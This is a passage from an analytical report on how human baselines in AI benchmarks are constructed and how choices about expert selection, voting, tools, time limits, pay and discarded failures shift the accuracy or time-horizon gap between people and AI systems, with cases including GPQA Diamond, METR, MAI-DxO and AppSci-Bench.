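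Researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a score of 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, from an October 2026 run by the research group Epoch AI. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows a top score of 95.45% in separate tests. The company has stopped running these tests on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

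The experts' 65% is for all 448 questions, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's 96.4% on Diamond. For Diamond alone, labindex, a site that collects benchmark results, gives an expert accuracy of 81.3%, which cuts the model's lead from 31 points to 15. Diamond is supposed to contain only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right, so those two experts would have a perfect score on them. The 81.3% must therefore reflect exceptions to the rule or answers from other experts. If it comes from the experts who did the checking, the selection has raised it. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a lower score, 69.7%, for a separate group of experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over that group is about 27 points.

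The selection had the opposite effect on outsiders. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of the three outsiders who tried them answered correctly, so outsiders as a group could not have scored above 33%. Part of any system's lead over them on Diamond therefore comes from how the questions were selected.

### Knowing the material

Two people with the same training can differ in how well they know the material they are working with. The clearest measurement of this difference comes from software work rather than question answering, but it isolates familiarity with the material fairly well. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, asked outside contractors to fix problems in one of its code repositories and compared them with the repository's maintainers, the staff who look after that code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*,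 report that the contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long.

The range comes from four problems. Maintainers graded the contractors' solutions from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could use the solution as it was and 0.25 meant it needed changes first.

| Problem | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 |
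| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 |

The contractors were skilled professionals, but they had to find their way around unfamiliar code and sometimes didn't know the tools it used. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files. With a limit of one hour per problem, the maintainers would have finished all four and the contractors none, although most of the difference was probably in what they already knew about the code. (With only four problems, the exact multiples mean little, and the contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version.)

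The AI models METR tested, which are now old, did about as well as expected from the contractors' times and much worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A company comparing a system with "a programmer" could reach either conclusion, depending on which kind of programmer it used.

The same problem arises when a system answers questions about a firm's contracts or a hospital's records. Staff who wrote the documents may remember an answer that an equally qualified outsider needs an hour to find. The right baseline is those staff if the system is meant to replace them, or the outsider if it is meant to help new recruits.

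### Twelve accountants

Human scores can depend a lot on the combination of people and test. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which the company Mercor gave four tasks to 12 licensed accountants working without AI. Each task imitated closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

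The accuracy gap is about +63 points against the average accountant and about +10 against the highest human score. Barton calls the 12 participants junior, though they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the participants did slightly better than expected if they count as junior, but much worse if they count as mid-level.

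The task authors had reasons to expect low scores. They had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and had added realistic requirements that were easy to miss. The requirements built on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin much of the result. Suppose a final figure depends on ten details. An accountant who catches each detail 90% of the time will get the figure right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a system that catches each one 99% of the time will get it right 90% of the time, so a 9-point difference on each detail becomes a 55-point difference in the score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. One task author thought the traps were realistic and that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

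This explanation makes the 37% a poor estimate of how well accountants do at work, where they know the client and somebody usually checks the figures. It casts less doubt on Claude's result, because Claude faced the same traps and caught them all. Claude's lead is real on tasks of this kind, where the files contain everything needed. The study did not test other parts of the job, such as talking to clients.

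Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells benchmarks, data and the services of human experts. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move on to tasks that were previously impossible or too expensive, which would create demand for new benchmarks. This doesn't justify rejecting the scores, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the study with accountants who know the company's books.

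### Average, best and majority scores

The accountants' results included two human scores, an average and a best. The invented test from the start of this report shows how far apart such scores can be. In that test, a system answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and five people average 79. Suppose each person has a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The table gives four ways to state their score.

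| Human score | Value (%) | Accuracy gap | Equivalent for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 79 | +5 | average of single runs |
| Best person | about 84 | about 0 | best of five runs |
| Majority answer | 93 | −9 | most common answer in five runs |
| At least one person correct | almost 100 | −16 | any of five runs correct |

The average suits a claim about a typical person, but it can hide a wide spread. An average of 79 could mean that all five people scored 79, in which case the system outscores everyone, or that half of a larger group scored 98 and the other half 60, in which case it outscores only half of them. Reporting the share of people the system outscores would distinguish these cases, as it does in the comparison of Claude with the accountants, where Claude outscored all 12.

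The person with the highest score in the table is no more able than the others. Among five equally able people who take a 100-question test, the luckiest will score about 5 points above their true level, and the gap is larger on a shorter test. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the famous contests against machines in chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* used champions such as Garry Kasparov and Ken Jennings. These champions had proved themselves before the match, so they were not selected for being lucky on the day. A researcher without a champion can get the same protection by choosing the best person on half of the questions and measuring that person's score on the other half.

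For the majority score, a question counts as correct when at least three of the five people get it right. If each person has a 79% chance, the chance of this is 10 × 0.79³ × 0.21² + 5 × 0.79⁴ × 0.21 + 0.79⁵, or 93%. Voting helps because one person's mistake is usually outvoted, but it lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong. If each person has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time. On a test where each person has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, the average person and the majority would both score about 65%.

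A majority baseline is appropriate when a panel makes the decision, or when researchers want to estimate what careful people would agree on. It tends to overstate how accurate one person would be. On RTE, one of the GLUE tasks, Nangia and Bowman's majority vote of five crowd workers scored 93.6% and the best system scored 85.1%, a gap of −8.5 points. If the workers' mistakes were independent, single workers must have averaged about 79%, which is 6 points below the system. If the workers nearly always agreed with each other, single workers would have scored close to 93.6%. Their actual average was probably between these two figures, so the published scores don't show whether the system was more or less accurate than one crowd worker.

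Voting also makes it less clear that the GLUE estimate was conservative. The workers had little training, which lowered their score, but combining their answers by vote raised it. When Nangia and Bowman counted only examples on which all five workers agreed, people's average rose from 87.1 to 93.7. BERT's average rose by less, so it went from 6.6 points behind people to 10.2 points behind. Keeping only unanimous examples removes ambiguous ones, along with many on which people would have made mistakes.

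Benchmarks sometimes mix these methods in a single headline score without indicating it there. SuperGLUE's overall human score combines majority votes on most tasks with a plain average on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Tedeschi and colleagues report that four people scored between 79% and 82% on WiC, averaging 80%. If five people with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. WiC was one of the few SuperGLUE tasks on which people still outscored AI systems in 2023, and majority voting would probably have increased their lead.

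### When one correct person is enough

The last row of the table counts a question as solved if at least one person gets it right. Suppose ten people each have a 30% chance of solving a question, independently of one another. Each person fails with probability 0.7, so all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remaining 97%. For N independent people who each succeed with probability p, the formula is

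1 − (1 − p)^N.

An any-person score of 97% can therefore come from ten people who each have only a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. A system with the same chance would score 30% with one try per question, a gap of −67 points. If it had ten tries and got credit when any of them succeeded, it would also score 97%. An any-person score from N people should be compared only with a system's score from N tries.

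Ten answers, whether from people or a system, also leave a user with no way to choose unless somebody can recognize the correct one. A majority vote at least produces a single answer.

People's successes are rarely independent, mainly because some questions are harder than others. If half the questions have a 55% chance of success and half a 5% chance, the average is still 30%, but ten people will together solve only about 70% of the questions, not 97%. Shared misconceptions and misleading wording have the same effect. In the Dutch word puzzles discussed earlier, individual judgments were right 54% of the time. If the three judgments per puzzle had been independent, about 90% of the puzzles would have had at least one correct answer, but only 157 of 200 (78.5%) did.

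Repeated runs of one system aren't independent. They come from the same model with the same training, so they may repeat each other's mistakes more often than a group of strangers would. Giving the system and the group the same number of tries makes the comparison much fairer, but it doesn't give the system the group's variety. Pooling answers from several models would come closer, though the result would describe a collection of systems rather than one.

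Any-person scores are almost worthless for multiple-choice questions, because if ten people guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. These scores work best when answers are hard to guess, as with the abstract ARC puzzles, for which researchers have published both average and any-person scores.

Researchers should use an any-person score only to check that questions are solvable, and should keep it separate from the baseline. METR had people complete each of its software tasks at least once to confirm that the tasks were possible. Many of those attempts came from METR's own staff or followed different procedures, so Kwa and colleagues excluded them from the timed human baselines.

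## Instructions, tools and number of tries

Scores also depend on what instructions people and AI systems get, what they may look up and how many times they may answer. When these conditions differ between the two, the accuracy gap partly reflects that difference. Some mismatches change the gap by only a percentage point or two, but others change which side scores higher.

### Instructions and examples

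One such reversal concerns the nested sentences mentioned earlier, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes right before it, and "are" has to agree with "keys", much further back. In work from 2021 and 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences like this. People had to spot sentences with a wrong verb form, while a model got credit for giving the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. On some of the hardest sentences, the models did worse than chance, and people did better.

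As noted earlier, only the people had been trained. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, gave the models a few example sentences, still much less preparation than the people had received. Large models then outperformed the people and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given.

Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found signs that people did no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them. A fair comparison would have given training to both people and models, or to neither. The models did better than people when both had training, and neither did well on the hardest sentences without it.

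The examples may have taught the models something they didn't know, in which case their success is weak evidence of what they had already learned about grammar. The same concern applies to the people's training, which is a reason to report scores with and without preparation for both groups.

Later work found similar effects from the way researchers ask a question. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked language models whether sentences were grammatical and found them much less accurate than people. Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the models did far better on the same constructions when researchers compared the probabilities they gave to good and bad sentences. In another 2024 study, Hu and Frank found that more demanding ways of asking lowered the scores of small models more than those of large ones. (All these models are obsolete, but researchers can still make the same mistakes with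 new ones.)

Instructions can also contain hints. For the test of pictures from daily life described earlier, Li and colleagues told their six undergraduates to look actively for visual clues. Similar advice raised the accuracy of all three models they tried it on, but the models' main scores come from runs without it. The students could also do limited text searches to recall facts. Both differences favoured the students, so they can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points higher.

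Hints help some test-takers more than others. When the researchers supplied the correct clue for each picture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 41% to 56%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 57% to 59%. Giving the clues to only the AI systems or only the people could therefore change the gap between them by anywhere from 2 to 15 points.

### When identical conditions are unfair

People and systems need different help to understand the same task, so treating them identically isn't enough to fix these problems. For example, people may need to learn an interface that the system never uses. If a person who can answer 90% of the questions on a 100-question test gets only 5 of the first 10 right while learning the interface, and then 81 of the other 90, they score 86. A system that scores 88 then appears to be 2 points ahead. With ten unscored practice questions, the person would score 90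 and lead by 2.

Practice questions should teach people only how to use the interface. If they also teach people how to solve the problems, the system's prompt should include the same questions and their answers. No practice question should appear in the scored test.

An AI system may need instructions about the format of its answer that a person who clicks on an option doesn't need. In the test of questions about sounds, Jin and colleagues scored the models' answers in two ways. One model, MERaLiON 2, got 21.6% on auditory processing when its answers had to match the answer key word for word, but 46.3% when a language model judged whether the meaning was the same. If people had clicked on their answers and the model had been scored by the strict rule, up to 25 points of the gap could have come from how the model phrased its answers. Clear format instructions, a more lenient scoring method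 or both would remove most of this effect.

The form of the question raises the same issue. A puzzle that people see as a coloured grid may reach a language model as rows of digits. Giving people the digits would make the conditions identical, but the result would be a poor measure of how well people solve visual puzzles. The opposite mistake is to give the system a written description of a photograph that people have to inspect for themselves. Whoever wrote the description has already interpreted the photograph for the system, which shifts the gap in the system's favour.

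Conditions for people and models are harder to match with sound, because a person can't go back over it without replaying it. Clips in the memory section of Jin and colleagues' test last 47 seconds on average, and in one task a speaker keeps adding, removing and moving items on a list. A person who hears the clip once has to remember the list, but one who can replay it can write the list down, so the task no longer tests memory. A model usually has the whole recording in its input while it answers, which is closer to replay. A single hearing is still the right condition for claims about following live speech, while replay is right for claims about extracting information from recordings.

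### Tries and feedback

Extra tries can also reverse the gap. If a system scores 60% on a single try and a person scores 75%, the gap is −15 points. If the system gets three independent tries and only one has to be correct, its score rises to 94% by the formula given earlier, and the gap becomes +19 points.

When a system gets three tries at a question and any correct answer counts, it receives hidden feedback, because the scorer uses the answer key to pick out the successful try. The equivalent for a person is to answer, be told if the answer is wrong, and try again up to twice more. This is still not an exact match, because the person knows which answers to avoid. On a question with four options, someone who guesses has a 25% chance of being right on the first try. A second guess that avoids the first answer raises the overall chance to 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 50%.

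A system that runs several times and votes among its own answers still submits only one answer, without seeing the answer key, so it is fair to compare it with a person who submits one answer. Researchers should report the extra runs because they add to the system's cost.

Feedback on one question can also help people answer later ones. If a researcher tells people after each question whether they were right, they can learn from their earlier answers, whereas a system usually answers each question with no record of the previous ones. The simplest solution is to give people no feedback until the end. If the claim is about how fast each side learns, the researcher can instead keep the feedback and add the earlier questions, the system's answers and whether each answer was correct to the system's prompt.

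### Physicians with and without references

Reference materials were central to a dispute about MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients. The system has one language model play five doctors, including one who ranks the likely diagnoses, one who chooses tests and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

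Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with access to the case file reveals only what they ask for. They may submit only one final diagnosis. Another model compares this with the published diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of physicians, scored 79.9% with OpenAI's o3 model and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. o3 scored 78.6% without the panel, so most of the lead came from the model itself. The panel's main benefit was to reduce the estimated cost of testing from $7,850 to $2,397 per case.

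Both sides had the same opening text, the same source of information and a single try. But the physicians had to work without the references that doctors would normally consult for a rare disease. This restriction was defensible because the journal prints the diagnosis with each case, so a physician with a search engine might find it. The article might likewise have been in a model's training data. To check for this, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended.

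In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians. Critics could object to the choice of cases as well as to the physicians' lack of reference materials. In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, The Stack asked whether the system was good at "finding zebras, not recognising horses" ("zebra" is medical slang for a rare illness). The physicians were also generalists, whereas hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams.

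A paper published in *Science* in October 2026 addressed two of these objections. Microsoft announced the paper in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). A Korean news article, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), reports scores for physicians with and without textbooks and web search, and scores on a separate set of emergency cases.

| Comparison | Physicians (%) | MAI-DxO (%) | Accuracy gap |
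|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians without references | 22 | 83 | +61 |
| Very hard cases, physicians with references | 36 | 83 | +47 |
| More typical emergency cases | 47 | 80 | +33 |

If the physicians in the first two rows were equally able, having references raised their score by 14 points. The objection was therefore sound, but the lack of references accounts for less than a quarter of the 61-point gap. The effect on headlines was larger. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as physicians, compared with more than four times in 2025, although the system's own score had hardly changed.

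The emergency cases, which came from a database of American hospital visits, address the complaint about rare diagnoses. The gap was smaller on these cases, so the choice of rare and difficult cases had probably widened it, but a 33-point lead is still large.

The new study doesn't show how the system compares with specialists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle the hard cases. The tests were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. A study at a Boston hospital is meant to test the system in real care.

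### People unaided, with ordinary tools or with AI

Researchers can test people unaided, with their ordinary tools or with an AI assistant. An unaided baseline suits claims about what people know or can work out in their heads, and is most naturally compared with a system that also cannot look anything up. If only the system can search, the gap partly measures the value of a search engine. In the PubHealthBench comparison, by contrast, people could search but GPT-4.5 could not.

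A claim about people at work calls for their normal tools, but "ordinary tools" is becoming harder to define. Many professionals now use AI every day, and some search engines put an AI-written answer above the links. A researcher who allows web search but wants a baseline without AI has to say so and block those answers. (Catching people who use AI anyway is a separate problem.)

A baseline for people who use AI measures the person and the AI together. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is an example, although its tasks involve building software rather than answering questions. A person or an AI system must build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. The builder interviews a simulated client, who reveals many requirements only when asked, and the researchers then test the finished agent on new cases.

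Two people attempted each of the seven tasks. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared these people's results with those of their own automated builder, AppSci-Agent, running the same model. The scores below are averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | People with Claude Code | AppSci-Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
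| Checking invoices | 99 | 72 | −27 |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 54 | 35 | −19 |
| Bank customer support | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| Airline customer support | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Making slides | 54 | 70 | +16 |

Across the seven tasks, people averaged 58 and AppSci-Agent 54. A headline could say that people are 4 points better than AI at building agents, but both scores depend on Opus 4.8. The gap is an estimate of what a person adds to the model, and it says nothing about how well these people would have done without it. (With two people per task, the individual rows are also very uncertain. On customer calls, one scored 45 and the other 74.)

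The gap is unreliable even as an estimate of what people add, because Claude Code and AppSci-Agent run the model in different ways. The researchers also tested Claude Code running Opus 4.8 without a person. It scored 53 on finding policy violations, almost the same as the 54 for people who used it, and on a stricter measure that takes the lowest score from three builds on each test case. Most of the people's 19-point lead on this task may therefore have come from Claude Code. On the strict measure, Claude Code alone scored 65 on customer calls and 63 on customer records, above the people's average of 60.

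In the interviews, people drew out 83% of the client's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 in AppSci-Agent and 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure. To find out how much this improved the finished agents, the researchers would need to compare people using Claude Code with Claude Code alone, scored in the same way. A group of people working without AI would show how much Claude Code helped.

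An older Google study of AMIE, a language model for medical diagnosis, included all of these conditions. Clinicians and AMIE each listed up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, and a list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere on it. Clinicians scored about 34% unaided, 44% with search and other ordinary references, and 52% with AMIE's help. AMIE alone scored 59%, so its lead was 25, 15 or 7 points depending on what the clinicians could use.

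Clinicians using AMIE did better than those using search but worse than AMIE alone, so they must sometimes have left out correct diagnoses that it would have listed. People who can use a system will not necessarily match its accuracy. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the clinicians also saw the patient's history and test results, while AMIE had only the history. The extra information favoured the clinicians, so it can't explain AMIE's lead and probably made that lead smaller.

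## Time limits, pay and people who run out of time

A human score also depends on how long people work before they answer. More time usually means more correct answers, up to a point, so a human baseline is one point on a curve of accuracy against time. The time limit, the instructions and the pay all affect when people stop.

### Speed and accuracy

Someone who answers a hard multiple-choice question immediately is mostly guessing. Their accuracy rises quickly as they read and think, then levels off when more thinking stops helping. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and often describe it with a curve like this one:

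A(t) = c + (m − c) × (1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ)).

Here A(t) is accuracy after t seconds, c is the accuracy of pure guessing, and m is the accuracy people would reach with unlimited time. The delay d is the time it takes to read the question, and τ (tau) controls how slowly accuracy climbs towards m after that.

In an invented test with four options per question, c is 25%, m is 85%, d is 10 seconds and τ is 30 seconds. The table compares people's scores with a system's score of 75%.

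| Time per question (seconds) | People (%) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | +33 |
| 40 | 63 | +12 |
| 70 | 77 | −2 |
| 100 | 82 | −7 |

The system is 33 points more accurate than people or 7 points less accurate, depending only on the time limit for people's answers. With no limit, it would be 10 points less accurate.

Wijk and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind in 2024 on RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. When experts and AI systems had two hours per problem, the best systems scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the systems. (Those systems are now long out of date.)

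People also choose how much of the allowed time to use, since someone with a 100-second limit can still answer after 20 seconds. Instructions affect that choice. METR currently asks people to finish most of its tasks as quickly as possible, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours and were told to get the highest score they could.

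Many models answer more accurately when they write out more reasoning first, much as people do when they have more time. Comparing hurried people with a model on its most thorough setting therefore favors the model, so the report should include the model's setting along with the people's time limit.

### Ways to set a limit

The simplest choice is to set no time limit, so that people stop when they think they have the answer or when continuing no longer seems worthwhile. This is suitable for checking that questions are solvable, but it doesn't guarantee that people will try as hard as they can, because those paid per question have a reason to hurry and those paid by the hour have a reason to linger. Researchers who set no limit should therefore report how long people took.

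A fixed limit is easier to describe and repeat, and it suits claims about work with a deadline. It also makes scores depend partly on reading speed, which disadvantages slow readers and people working in a second language. Giving a system the same number of minutes does little to make the comparison fair, because a person needs about 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word story and a language model can process it in seconds.

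For very hard questions, the main danger may be that people give up too soon. A minimum working time, such as the two hours required in LiveBrowseComp, guards against this but doesn't ensure that people concentrate throughout. It is also expensive, since each failed attempt costs at least $60 at $30 an hour.

An employer may care more about money than time, and could give people and systems the same budget. Suppose a person earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each question, at a cost of $5. If one run of a system costs 10 cents, $5 buys 50 runs, and the employer would need a way to choose among the 50 answers. If the budget is 10 cents instead, the person gets only 12 seconds. Equal budgets can therefore put people and systems under very different conditions, and the comparison goes out of date whenever prices change.

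A comparison of effort has to include failed attempts. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied AI systems on problems from a website where people use mathematics and programming to find a numerical answer. They measured a model's effort on each problem as the total text it generated across its attempts, divided by the number of correct attempts. If a model makes five attempts of equal length and one succeeds, its effort on that problem is the length of all five attempts.

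Counting only successful attempts would favor a model that commits to one idea at the start, succeeds quickly if the idea is right, and otherwise fails. Whether failed attempts were counted made a large difference, because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as much text as the median successful one.

Holmes and Schmitt could not do the same for people, because the website records only correct answers. They used the five fastest human times for each problem, which they note are probably shorter than a typical strong solver would need. The measure of the models' effort includes their failures, while the human times leave out everyone who failed and nearly everyone who was slow.

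### Sixty, 90 and 120 seconds

Few researchers have tried several time limits on the same kind of question. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) did so in a pilot for a study of whether written arguments help people judge answers. Crowd workers chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. They could read the question for as long as they liked before starting a timer that revealed the passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw short quotations from it as evidence, and some saw the quotations and an argument for each answer.

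The limit was 60 seconds in the first round. Several workers said this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. Accuracy rose only slightly. In the third round they compared 90 seconds with 120, and people did slightly worse with 120. Extra time helped most when people had only the passage. Overall, the researchers concluded that changing the limit within the range of 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference.

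Other results suggest that people were far from their maximum accuracy, although this one could mean that they had reached it. In two minutes, a person can read about a tenth of the passage. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, workers who saw only the passage got between 63% and 70% right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, while guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues, who created the questions, reported 93.5% for people who could read the whole passage, even though they had four options instead of two.

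Accuracy is probably flat between time limits of one and two minutes and rises again at longer ones. People with a minute or two can search the passage for words from the question, and another 30 seconds of searching may add little. With 20 minutes, they can read the passage properly. A researcher who tests only limits between one and two minutes might wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter.

The pilot has two other weaknesses as evidence about time. The longer limits came in later rounds, when workers had more practice, although practice should have made those limits look better. Many workers may also not have needed the extra time, because half of those in the main experiment submitted an answer within 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what they saw.

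Parrish and colleagues also found that workers with longer average times were no more accurate. Extra time may still help individual workers, since slower ones may need it to reach the same accuracy.

### How METR times people

METR uses human times as its measure of difficulty, so how it treats people who fail affects every result. Its tasks are mostly software and research work rather than question answering, but it has documented its timing unusually well. Kwa and colleagues describe the procedure for the 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's main collection:

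1. METR recruited skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.
2. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.
3. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, and discarded failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools.
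4. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If nobody had succeeded, researchers estimated the length.
5. It ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve of success against task length.

(Elsewhere the paper gives the same 286 successes out of 558 attempts, a total that includes RE-Bench. The success rate is 62% on the first count and 51% on the second.)

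The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. For times of one hour and four hours, it is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. A few very slow people affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, and METR found that it predicted AI success better. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

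The curve in the last step gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It may finish them much faster than that.

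### Dropping the failures

Kwa and colleagues used only successful attempts for two reasons. The first was cost, since measuring how success rises with time on every task would have taken many more baseliners. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI systems. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because of interruptions or boredom.

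The paper acknowledges that using only successful baseliners' times makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half of the baseliners would need two hours for a task and the other half ten. Nobody works for more than eight hours, so only the fast half succeed, and the recorded length is two hours. The geometric mean for everyone would have been about 4.5 hours. An AI system that completes the task gets credit for a two-hour task, which makes its time horizon too short. The paper says the bias is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

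Another error may have the opposite effect. METR says on its methods page that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals usually know more about the project they are working on, as METR's own maintainers did. Nobody has measured the net effect of the two errors, so the recorded lengths could be too short or too long overall.

### What the pay rewarded

METR's pay scheme caused some of the failures. According to Kwa and colleagues, it encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

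Suppose a contractor earns a $100 bonus for each success and has already spent an hour on a hard task. Three more hours would give a 20% chance of success, worth an average of $20, or about $7 an hour. A new task with a 60% chance of success in two hours is worth $30 an hour. The contractor has good reason to switch and does so, and the researcher records a failure that is poor evidence of what the contractor could have done.

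The effect shows up when METR treats the baseliners like AI systems and calculates their 50% horizon. It came out at about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to work for around eight hours. The paper calls this artificially low. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure it already outperformed the people whose times set the scale.

The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much these failures can affect a model's time horizon. It proposes comparing each model with the baseliners' actual success rate instead of a fixed 50%, so that the horizon is the task length at which the human success curve rises above the model's. This method gave a horizon of 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

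The author warned readers not to take that number literally, because when two curves are almost parallel, a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way. If better-motivated people were about twice as likely to complete METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes. The data therefore show that the model did about as well as baseliners who often had a financial reason to quit, but not whether it had caught up with software engineers.

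A researcher can remove most of people's reason to rush by paying for a session of fixed length and not letting them start the next task early. Bonuses should also match the claim the baseline is meant to support. A bonus for speed makes sense if the baseline measures how fast people work, but it lowers accuracy if people respond by checking their answers less.

A bonus for correct answers isn't always enough to discourage guessing. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, keeping the base pay low to discourage guessing. With two options, a guesser would average 35 cents per question, and a worker who is right 65% of the time would average 41. But if the careful worker takes 90 seconds per question and the guesser takes 15, the careful worker would earn $16.40 an hour and the guesser $84. The researchers also needed check questions to catch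 people who weren't trying. Paying a bonus only for accuracy above the guessing rate would have made guessing much less profitable.

### The 2026 reanalyses

The paper's results for AI systems are now out of date. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. As horizons grew, the estimates came to depend on the longest tasks, which have the weakest human data. When METR (2026) expanded its test to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the other 26.

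In a March research note, METR (2026) found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task recorded at three hours from one person's time could easily take a typical baseliner one hour or nine. If the errors are independent, averaging four successful times narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.65.

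These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include many on which people happened to be slow or the estimate was too high. Their true lengths are probably shorter. Correcting for this in the note lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7.6, but the plausible reduction ranged from zero to 60%. This bias makes the strongest systems look better. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, but the note didn't model those attempts, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

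Errors in human times affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time were 30% too short, every horizon would also be 30% too short, but the doubling time would not change. An error only in the times for long tasks would affect growth rates more, because newer systems are the ones that complete those tasks. METR acknowledged in its January note that such an error could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025.

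Outside statisticians found problems with shorter tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task and used an expert's value instead of measured times for 29% of the tasks. They found that human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI systems overall, but almost useless for tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

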